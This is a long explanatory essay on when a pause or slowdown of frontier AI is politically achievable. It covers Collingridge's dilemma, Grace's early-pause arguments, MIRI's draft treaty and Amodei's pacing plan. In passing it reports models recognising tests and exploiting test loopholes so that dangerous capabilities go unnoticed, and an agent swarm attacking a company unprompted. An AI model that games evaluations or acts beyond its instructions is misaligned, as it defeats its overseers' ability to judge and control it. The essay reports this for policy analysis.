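# Pausing AI early on weak evidence or late against strong incentives to defect: which delays are politically achievable

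## Why an early pause and a late pause are each hard

A pause in frontier AI development is a halt to training more capable AI systems, either for a set time or until some stated condition holds. Frontier AI means the most capable systems at a given time, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind spend heavily to build stronger ones. A slowdown reduces the pace without stopping development. Supporters of a pause mostly want time, for safety research and for laws and institutions to catch up. They disagree about when to begin, and the timing greatly affects whether any government or company could bring a pause about.

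An early pause is hard to enact because most voters and officials don't yet see the danger as evident. The government has to ask an industry, its investors and its customers to give up visible gains on the strength of forecasts and laboratory tests, and it may well lose the vote. If it waits until AI is close to automating its own development, or to giving one state a decisive military advantage (a lead large enough to overpower or coerce its rivals), a pause becomes hard to maintain. By then the danger may be plain to everyone, but so are the rewards, and a company or country that carries on while the others stop could take them.

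### The general problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described a more general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), he argues that society can control a technology early on but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so, and that by the time the harms are apparent "control has become costly and slow". People learn what a technology does by seeing it used at scale, but over the same years companies, workers and customers come to depend on it and resist changes to it. Collingridge called this process entrenchment.

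The AI version of this problem is called the "evidence dilemma". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the term because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who act too early can entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations. Collingridge's regulator who waits knows what to do but finds it expensive, whereas a policymaker who waits too long on AI may find that the harm has already happened. Waiting may not make the risks clearer, either. The report, whose evidence stops in December 2025, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could escape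 notice before release.

Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge identified other obstacles, which later writers tend to neglect. One is competition between firms or nation-states, which narrows the options that influential people will consider until they are competing only over who gets furthest along the same path. Another is scale, because long lead times, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure make a mistaken decision slow and expensive to undo. Both apply readily to frontier AI, whose developers race one another and have announced data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars.

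*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews forty years of regulation and concludes that experience refutes Collingridge's dilemma in its extreme form. Industrial democracies put millions of dirty cars on the road and then cleaned them up. They also ran airlines and, for the most part, nuclear plants with few deaths. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* goes further and denies that Collingridge had found a true dilemma. But according to the UCLA article, late regulation can catch up only if the damage in the meantime does not become sudden or irreversible, and people who fear a catastrophe from AI reject that assumption.

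The same article sorts risks by how well societies have handled them, and it treats frontier AI as a mixed case. Societies have struggled with newly identified causes of harm and with technologies whose capabilities are diffuse and hard to define, and AI is both. They have done better when the danger is concentrated in a few facilities run by technically competent organisations. Training the largest models resembles that at least a little.

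### What a pause could cover, and who could pause

A pause usually means that companies stop training models but keep using and selling the ones they already have. It could instead apply to release, so that new models stay inside the company, or to internal use, so that the company's own researchers stop working with its strongest models. The choice affects what the pause achieves and whether anyone can check it.

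A halt to release is the easiest to observe, because customers would notice a breach at once, but it doesn't restrict how a company uses its models internally. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how far Anthropic's models were speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the systems behind the speed-up were unreleased, and three of them finished training between July and October. A halt to internal use, unlike a ban on release, would have slowed that work directly. It also bears on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. But internal use is hard for outsiders to observe. METR had access because Anthropic invited it in, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic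 in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company still redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Training is somewhere in between, because it needs a lot of computing hardware, but that hardware has other uses. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* concedes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

A single company can pause immediately, without a new law or anyone else's consent. Anthropic says this too, but adds that stopping alone would change who leads without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. The company has an interest in this argument, which excuses it from going first, though that does not make it wrong. A country can do more because its laws bind every developer on its territory, so none of them loses ground to a domestic competitor by obeying. The country as a whole then loses ground to foreign rivals, and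 defence and trade ministries object as well as companies.

A joint pause by rivals would remove that loss if it held, but it requires the most arrangement in advance. According to Anthropic, several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. States have built verification regimes for other weapons and technologies (the essay's example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty), but the infrastructure and trust took decades to build.

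Agreement at one of these levels does not carry over to the next. In September 2026, after several hacking incidents involving AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown, a smaller request than a pause. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, The Indian Express reports, but Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not.

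### Political support and the temptation to defect

Most arguments about when to pause AI compare political support for a pause with the temptation to defect from it. Political support is backing from voters, officials and the companies the pause would bind. There has to be enough of it to adopt the pause, accept the resulting losses and punish breaches. The temptation to defect is what a party would gain by continuing, openly or in secret, while the others hold back.

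Evidence of danger and the incentive to defect may both rise with capability. Stronger systems cause more visible trouble, which wins supporters for a pause, but they are also worth more in revenue and military power. Anthropic calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", since a developer that kept going could inherit the lead. This makes the AI case harder than Collingridge's original, in which early control was easy and only knowledge was missing. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts the ability to build political support as part of control, and support is hard to build while little is known, so an early pause can also fail for lack of control.

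The numbers below are invented for illustration and are not estimates. AI passes through five stages of capability. Support for a pause and temptation to defect are both scored from 0 to 100, on a common scale chosen so that a pause can begin and hold at any stage where support exceeds temptation.

| Stage of capability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support, if alarm comes early | 10 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 65 |
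| Support, if alarm comes late | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 65 |
| Temptation, if it climbs steeply | 20 | 25 | 35 | 55 | 90 |
| Temptation, if it levels off | 20 | 25 | 35 | 45 | 50 |

If alarm comes early and the temptation to defect rises steeply, a pause is not feasible at stage 1, when support is 10 and temptation is 20. It becomes feasible at stage 2 and remains so through stage 4, when the margin has narrowed to 60 against 55, but is no longer feasible at stage 5. If temptation rises steeply but alarm comes late, support eventually reaches the same 65 as with early alarm, but it is below temptation at every stage, so a pause is never feasible. If alarm comes late and temptation levels off, perhaps because inspectors have become good at catching cheats, a pause becomes feasible only at stage 5. If alarm comes early and temptation levels off, a pause is feasible from stage 2 onward.

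People who disagree about when to pause often disagree about which of these pairings is closest to reality. Someone who expects the first will want to act at stage 2 or 3, when someone who expects the third would be wasting effort by trying.

The time available, however, depends on how long each stage lasts. If each lasts a year, governments have three years to act in the first case. If development runs twice as fast, they have eighteen months, while the verification regimes that Anthropic cites took decades. The single test of support against temptation is also crude, because each party has its own gains and fears, which game models represent separately.

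Support for a pause and the temptation to defect from it affect each other, and the rows move separately only because they are made up. A model that completes a month of research unaided would frighten people, and it would also show every rival how valuable a lead is. Fear of rivals can lower support directly, because an official who expects the other side to cheat has less reason to back a pause at home. Verification reduces temptation by making secret defection less rewarding, and it raises support by reassuring those who would back a pause if they could trust it. Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same, so its support depends on the temptation being under control first. A pause that works holds capability near the stage where it began, so temptation stops growing unless chips and research methods keep improving in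 the meantime.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions to METR's assessment in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. If he is right, some of the evidence most likely to persuade the public cannot be published safely.

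### Where AI stood in late 2026

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Anthropic's essay traces it from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours for a model of early 2026, doubling roughly every four months, and to at least 16 hours for a later model, near the limit of what METR's tasks could then measure. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported in November that gains were fast and becoming harder to measure. The models' judgement lagged behind these gains. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The time-horizon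 scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found the jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that horizons on real research work are far shorter and grow more slowly.

AI's share of the laboratories' own research is even harder to measure. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, but lines of code overstate productivity. In a more direct assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up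 to AI, with great uncertainty, and cautioned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that earlier growth may have been unusually slow. Humans still directed the research, and AI mostly assisted.

A pause counts as early while most voters and officials do not see the danger, and as late once capability is close to certain thresholds. Both can be true at once, so these figures alone cannot settle whether "early" has passed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), went further and judged that Anthropic had passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety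 policy. If she is right and public alarm still lags, the late-alarm rows of the table are the ones to worry about.

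## The case for pausing as soon as possible

Advocates of an early pause accept that governments have few means of stopping AI development and that few politicians want to use them. They think pausing would itself create the means and the political support, and that both become harder to create with every year of delay.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) urged people who feared a catastrophic machine to consider preventing its construction, as well as the usual plan of building a safer one first. In the summer of 2026, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, published a short case for pausing as soon as possible, written for people who want a pause at some point but not yet. Some of them want the most advanced AI available for safety research during the pause. Others think that society will tolerate only a limited amount of pausing, or fear that the public will turn against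 AI safety if a pause comes and no danger appears. Some think that today's models are not dangerous. Grace offered four counterarguments and claimed only that they were "at least as likely to be true".

### How quickly development could stop

Grace argues that nobody can stop AI development at the moment they decide it has become dangerous, because arranging a halt takes time and the systems keep improving meanwhile. Anyone who plans to stop at the last safe moment therefore has to start arranging the halt that much earlier. If a halt took two years to arrange, and METR's time horizon kept doubling every four months, the horizon would double six times before the halt, a 64-fold increase.

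Some people who replied to her thought a basic halt could come much faster. One pointed to the US government's recent controls on Fable, an Anthropic model, as evidence that Washington can restrain AI quickly. The reader suggested that after a warning shot (an alarming incident short of catastrophe), the government could tell the largest American laboratories to stop and work out the details later. The reader guessed this would achieve about 80% of what a proper pause would. Getting China to join would take longer, but the United States could threaten to resume development if China refused.

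Another reader listed the steps to an international pause. Advocates have to win over officials and the public, and experts have to write rules for tracking chips. Governments then negotiate, try again when the first round fails, and perhaps agree to start two years later. Both readers could be right, because ordering a handful of American companies to pause is much simpler than arranging a pause that includes China. The Fable controls are weak evidence that even a domestic pause could happen quickly, since they affected the use of a finished model and left Anthropic free to train the next one.

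Waiting could also make a pause harder to impose. Stronger AI is more profitable, and AI that could speed up safety research could also speed up capabilities research, where progress is easier to measure. A few people with a strong model might then do work that used to require a large team, and inspectors would struggle to find them. People who make this argument concede that if AI takes many jobs, public anger might grow faster than profits, which would make a pause easier with time.

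### Whether one pause makes the next easier

Grace thinks a pause now would greatly raise the chance of another one later. Many people withhold their support because they believe a pause is impossible, and an actual pause would remove that reason. It would also leave people and rules in place for a second attempt. She argues that nobody should be trying the most important action in the world for the first time when it matters most.

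One reader replied with Covid-19 as a counterexample. Before 2020, most people presumably agreed that a pandemic could justify emergency measures. After governments imposed them, that agreement broke down, and opponents have since had years to organise. The reader doubted that countries are as prepared for a pandemic now as they were in 2020.

Others found the comparison unfair. Lockdowns disrupted everyone's daily life, whereas most people would barely notice a halt to training because they would keep the AI products they already use. The pandemic also produced useful experience, such as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that developed and mass-produced vaccines. A second AI pause would probably respond to more dangerous systems than the first, so the public would have more reason to accept it. The sceptic granted the scientific gains from Covid but was much less sure that the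 comparison carried over to AI. The sceptic still maintained that doing something once helps only if people judge, at the time and afterwards, that it was effective, fair and worthwhile.

Nobody in this exchange had data, and the sceptic admitted to relying on a personal impression. The comparison is still useful because it shows how an emergency can give a government better tools while making the public less willing to see them used again. After an AI pause, inspectors could likewise know where the chips are but voters could refuse to let them act on it. Grace's argument is stronger on the tools for a pause than on the public's willingness to accept one.

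Another commenter rated it "basically 50-50" whether an early pause makes a later one more or less likely. The commenter worried that if a pause came while the immediate risk was still low, powerful interests would point out, probably correctly, that it had done little to reduce the danger, and this would hurt the next proposal. If a success would help the cause about as much as a failure would hurt it, an early pause makes a later one more likely only if people are more likely than not to judge the early one worthwhile.

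A pause soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 would probably have failed that test. One researcher who favours a later international pause thinks a pause then would have achieved almost nothing useful. Some people who want a pause now agree with him about 2023 but think the systems of 2026 are dangerous enough to justify one. A pause would be more likely to look worthwhile if its sponsors stated in advance its purpose and what would count as success, such as completing a specified body of safety research.

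The commenter who gave even odds also feared that China would catch up if the United States paused alone. This objection bears on Grace's dismissal of "pausing credit", the idea that a society can pause for only a fixed number of months in total. Another reader replied that the limit is the pausing country's lead over its nearest rival. A developer six months ahead can stop for six months before someone less cautious takes the lead, and if it stops early it has no lead left for a later pause. A mutual pause doesn't use up the lead, and the reader knew of nobody who thought an international pause was feasible but could last only a few months. Grace did not specify whether she meant a unilateral or a mutual pause, and the objection is serious for a unilateral one.

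One critic feared that a pause would never end. He argued that governments created nuclear regulators whose only incentive was to prevent accidents, and that these regulators put nuclear power on hold permanently. He expected the same of any body created to stop AI. It is hard to address both his fear and the fear of a backlash, because a pause with a fixed end date reassures him but may end before it has achieved anything.

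### A discouraged public and late certainty

Grace says the American public largely hates AI but feels powerless because people believe nobody can stop technological progress. If they saw their institutions change the course of a technology, more of them would demand such changes. One reader objected that AI apps have been near the top of the download charts for years, which suggests that people's feelings are mixed. But downloads are weak evidence about support for a pause, because somebody can use a chatbot every day and still want the government to stop companies from building a much stronger one.

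The argument also depends on the pause visibly working. The public would not learn that it has power from a pause that companies evade or from an unannounced delay in training. If people loudly demand a pause and governments ignore them, that might even confirm their feeling of helplessness.

In her last argument, Grace answers the evidence dilemma by saying that some current models already seem dangerous to some degree, and that by the time everyone is confident of this, it will be far too late to begin arranging a pause. One reader added that to stop just before the catastrophic model, developers would have to understand the current one well enough to predict what its successor will do, and keep a very capable model contained while they decided. This weakens the plan of waiting for proof, but it doesn't show that the danger is near, and someone who thinks it is decades away can accept every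 step and still see no hurry.

### What "pause now" would mean

Several readers complained that Grace had not described a pause. It could mean a limit on the size of training runs, a moratorium on data centres in one country, or a ban on models that score higher than existing ones. Politicians might also enact a different pause from the one advocates imagine, for example one that exempts the National Security Agency. *We're Not Ready* similarly objects that calling for a pause now might produce only a partial one, which binds developers in some countries but not others.

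A reader defended Grace by interpreting her argument as a challenge to people to give a good reason not to want now whatever kind of pause they would support later. This is a reply to people who already have a plan, but it isn't a proposal a legislature can vote on. A proposal would also need to specify how the pause ends. Toby Ord, in an interview with Wiblin, prefers "moratorium" to "pause" because "pause" implies that development resumes automatically, whereas under a moratorium society has to make a decision first.

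In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, published a detailed draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt could last for decades, ending when, for instance, researchers had a record of solving safety problems over many years and experts agreed that their methods worked.

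The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses. It sorts new runs by size:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The agreement's upper limit is strict enough to rule out training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models, and companies could keep developing narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

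To enforce these limits, the coalition would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sit in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach the upper limit in under three hours, while 16 would need two years. Inspectors would therefore start with the largest sites, monitoring clusters above 10,000 chips from the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth, and spend two years finding the rest. Satellites can spot the big data centres, which can use as much electricity as a small city. To find the small ones, inspectors would rely on sales records, informants and monitoring of the black market. Sales records alone would miss many chips, because smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into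 China, according to Scher and colleagues.

The agreement would also restrict research, which the paper describes as regrettable but necessary. On average, better algorithms have cut the computation required for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without telling the coalition. A single invention can reduce the requirement faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven. Perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and the coalition would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This is probably the weakest part of the scheme, because inspectors can't detect an idea by its heat, as they can a large data center.

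A country that broke the rules would face sanctions first and, as a last resort, military strikes on its facilities. A country that wanted to withdraw would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. The authors also admit that the United States would give up its lead, the world would miss some of the benefits of AI, and a government could misuse the monitoring against its own citizens.

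Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because a pause would become harder to enforce. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments must control its use as well as stop further training, and that requires far more intrusive inspection. If AI can automate AI research, better algorithms could make up for the limits on hardware. Chips also spread with time, and governments that come to see AI as a military asset may build secret data centres, which Scher and colleagues think probably did not exist in 2025. They believe the agreement would work if governments adopted it at once, but warn that newer methods, which improve models by using more computation when the models run, could undermine a limit on training.

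The draft is already less effective by its own figures. If algorithms improved at the average rate, a developer could have matched DeepSeek-R1 within the 10²⁴ FLOP limit by the spring of 2026, about fifteen months after that model's release. The coalition could lower the limits, but each reduction would apply to more small laboratories and universities.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their abstract that the political will for this agreement does not exist. They outline a staged route to it, which they call one hypothetical path rather than a recommendation. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and early work on ways to track chips. They would then open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems, and notify each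 other before large training runs. Next they would negotiate the limits and test the inspections. The halt would begin only in the fourth stage, and the last two stages would be for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence.

The most detailed plan for an early pause begins with several steps that don't pause AI development. That fits Grace's point that stopping takes a long time, but a government could take the first two steps, claim credit for them, and stop there. A unilateral halt would be quicker, but the authors think it would achieve little, because an American pause might gain only six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They estimate that a pact between the two countries would last perhaps a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere.

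The authors expect leaders to find the missing will to act once they understand the risk, since even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough. One of their own examples suggests that understanding the risk may not be enough. Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, yet he runs xAI, which builds it, because he believes superintelligence would arrive without him. A head of state could reason the same way. The draft tries to address this by offering each side proof that the other has stopped, but that helps only after both have agreed to negotiate.

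### The letter of 2023 and the statement of 2025

Campaigners have twice publicly called for something close to an early pause. In March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research could continue and that products already on the market could stay in use.

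More than 1,100 people had signed the "pause AI" letter when Fortune (2023) reported on its launch, including Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, also signed (MIT Technology Review, *What's changed since the "pause AI" letter six months ago?*, 2023). The letter eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures.

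None of the leading laboratories paused. A year later, *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) still described an "out-of-control and unregulated race". Politicians did pay attention. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) lists a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. The institute organised the letter and had an interest in presenting these as its results. The EU had been working on its law since 2021, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released four months before the letter, would have drawn politicians' attention anyway.

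In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made its second request, a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that this was not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023. The first signatories included Prince Harry and Meghan, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By June 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures, according to the institute.

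The statement sets no training limit and no means of checking. In a later version of their paper, Scher and colleagues present their draft as what such a prohibition could look like. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* followed in March 2026, with a poll reporting majority support for a prohibition. The declaration opposes AI systems designed to be able to improve themselves without human involvement, which is closer to what the laboratories are now attempting.

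Neither campaign tested whether one pause makes the next easier, because neither produced a pause. They do provide some evidence about a related fear, that people who raise the alarm too early lose their audience. After the letter failed, a later statement still attracted four times as many signatures and a politically broader group of supporters. But signing a statement online requires little of the signer, and the letter called for all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems immediately, whereas the statement concerned a technology that did not yet exist. A person could therefore sign the statement and still want the laboratories to carry on with their current models.

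Some activists have since chosen a request that companies may find easier to grant. They planned a march on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for 11 July 2026 to ask each chief executive to promise publicly to pause if the others did. One organiser believes an earlier protest helped bring about Anthropic's conditional statement on pausing and a more general OpenAI statement supporting international coordination. Both statements came after the protest, but the organiser keeps private some of the evidence that the protest influenced them.

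## The case for saving the slowdown for the most dangerous stretch

Some people who fear advanced AI still oppose pausing now. They think a company or country can delay for only a limited time and should save that time until models are close to being dangerous, when safety research would achieve more and voters would be more willing to accept the sacrifices. Grace dismissed the idea that pausing is limited in this way, but these people answer that competition limits it, because a developer that stops alone can wait only until its nearest rival catches up.

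### The surgical pause

Scott Alexander's 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *Pause For Thought* set out an early version of this view. It surveyed a debate among people who all considered AI dangerous, none of whom would defend the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had requested that spring. Most people, Alexander wrote, expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, so the halt would change nothing. Chips would also keep improving during the halt, and companies would rush to use them when it ended, replacing gradual progress with a sudden jump (a problem known as compute overhang). And anyone who obeyed the pause would lose ground to those who ignored it.

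The "surgical pause" is also temporary, but its supporters want it to begin just before dangerous AI arrives, because researchers learn more from advanced models than from primitive ones. They want it to end just before a less careful rival takes the lead. In Alexander's example, the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the West should pause for slightly less than two years. The leading laboratory could in theory do this alone, without a law or a treaty, though it could gain more time with others' help.

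Alexander admitted that a developer might not know how close the danger was or how large its own lead was. Supporters suggested being very conservative about both. He called this more a plea to be strategic than a well-thought-out plan. His only firm conclusion was that nobody should pause for six months starting immediately.

### How much delay a lead can buy

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a single company could stop for a few months and the United States for a year at most, well short of the two years in Alexander's example.

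The American lead may be more durable than this. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to stop Chinese companies from cheaply replicating frontier models through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. To the extent that they rely on this, an American halt would slow them too. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, put American computing power at ten times China's and growing. A country with a tenth of the computing power might catch up with a leader that had paused, then struggle to go much further. Zvi, a blogger who follows AI closely, makes roughly this point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, where he rates the American lead higher than Amodei does. In *America First*, mtslive even asks whether the United States could slow down without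 China at all, since the case for global coordination assumes that China would otherwise overtake.

None of this helps a company that acts alone, because its nearest rivals are American and have plenty of chips. The limited-lead argument is therefore much stronger against a pause by Anthropic or OpenAI alone than against one that binds every American developer. It does not apply to a mutual pause that everyone keeps.

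### Whether waiting makes the time more useful

The case for waiting also holds only if a month of safety research on strong models is worth more than a month on weak ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 made little sense for this reason. He compares studying the alignment of that period's models, which couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he writes, are an almost endless source of insight into what goes wrong.

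Nora Belrose made a similar argument in the 2023 debate. She thought that theorising before there were interesting systems to test had been worse than useless, because it led the field into dead ends that still confuse it. Daniel Filan replied that some of that early work was right, and had even described something like the direction alignment research later took. Alexander concluded that a few of the early speculations held up but most now seem outdated. His conclusion mostly supports Belrose, though it also means that time without advanced models is worth something.

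Stronger models could also help by doing some of the safety research themselves. The 2026 evidence for this is less encouraging, since METR got no useful evaluations from the models it asked to design them. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, so although a stronger model may give researchers more to study, its behaviour in tests may be less reliable evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

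Waiting should bring political support too, if the evidence of danger improves. Amodei's change of mind fits this. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that in January 2026 Amodei still thought slowing AI was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. By September he was calling for a slowdown. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto expected the call to be well received because safety concerns had gone mainstream after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Alberto also thought the summer's hacks made Amodei's worries reasonable.

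Warnings that come too early can be held against later ones. In 2019, when Amodei was research director at OpenAI, the company withheld the full version of its model GPT-2 for fear of fake news and spam. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) brings this up to argue against his present proposals. But better evidence did not persuade everyone. Within three days of Amodei's September essay, President Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*

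### The calls for pacing in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development deliberately (The AI Daily Brief, *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down*, 2026). Amodei and several chief scientists and co-founders signed it. Anthropic endorsed the letter, saying that society needs tools for pacing development so that it can prepare (statement reproduced in Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

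The signers wanted to pace AI development, not pause it. Daniel Eth, whom Zvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not bolting on a rocket engine that nobody can switch off. Zvi thinks most signers want better chatbots and medicine but don't want superintelligence in 2027. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki went a little further. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

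Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Toby Ord about moratoriums, has argued for slowing down while models are near human level. That stretch suits the surgical pause because a model about as capable as a good researcher can do useful safety work, and people still have a reasonable chance of checking that work. Once models are far beyond human level, people may no longer be able to tell good work from bad.

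Amodei's September essay contains the fullest plan of this kind. He would slow the rate at which companies improve their models' capabilities, without halting training, and he thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever others did.
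2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. A model that could escape ordinary containment, for example, would have to pass certification before development went further, as CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí* describes. Since rivals that agree to slow down may break competition law, he wants the government to grant an exemption.
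3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone can verify them. With China he would start with something narrow, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement could come later.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation on five subjects: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. According to the outline in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it, and the government could block any of these steps.

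The most specific proposal, which Anthropic CEO Amodei recommends, would bar a company from using a new frontier model to improve future frontier models for 60 to 90 days after finishing it. A qualified agency could extend the wait, Freedom Bunker reports, and Amodei compares it to a control rod in a reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety research. Amodei says even a limited delay is enough to stop a new model from being used immediately to build its successor, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Anthropic had also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

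A fixed wait has little effect while AI development is slow and a large effect once it becomes fast. The table shows how many generations of models could be built in a year if each helped to build the next and work on the next began only after the wait. The building times are invented.

| Days needed to build a successor | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
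| 30 | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 73 | 19 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

If a successor takes six months to build, a 60-day wait slows the developer by a quarter, and probably by less in practice, because people and older models keep working during the wait. If a successor takes five days, the same wait cuts the number of generations by more than nine-tenths. The rule therefore concentrates the delay in the fastest stretch without anyone having to recognise that the stretch has begun. At five days per successor, Anthropic's 14 days would still allow 19 generations a year. But the table counts only generations, and a company could respond to the rule by making each one a bigger step.

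### Why Amodei rejects a full pause

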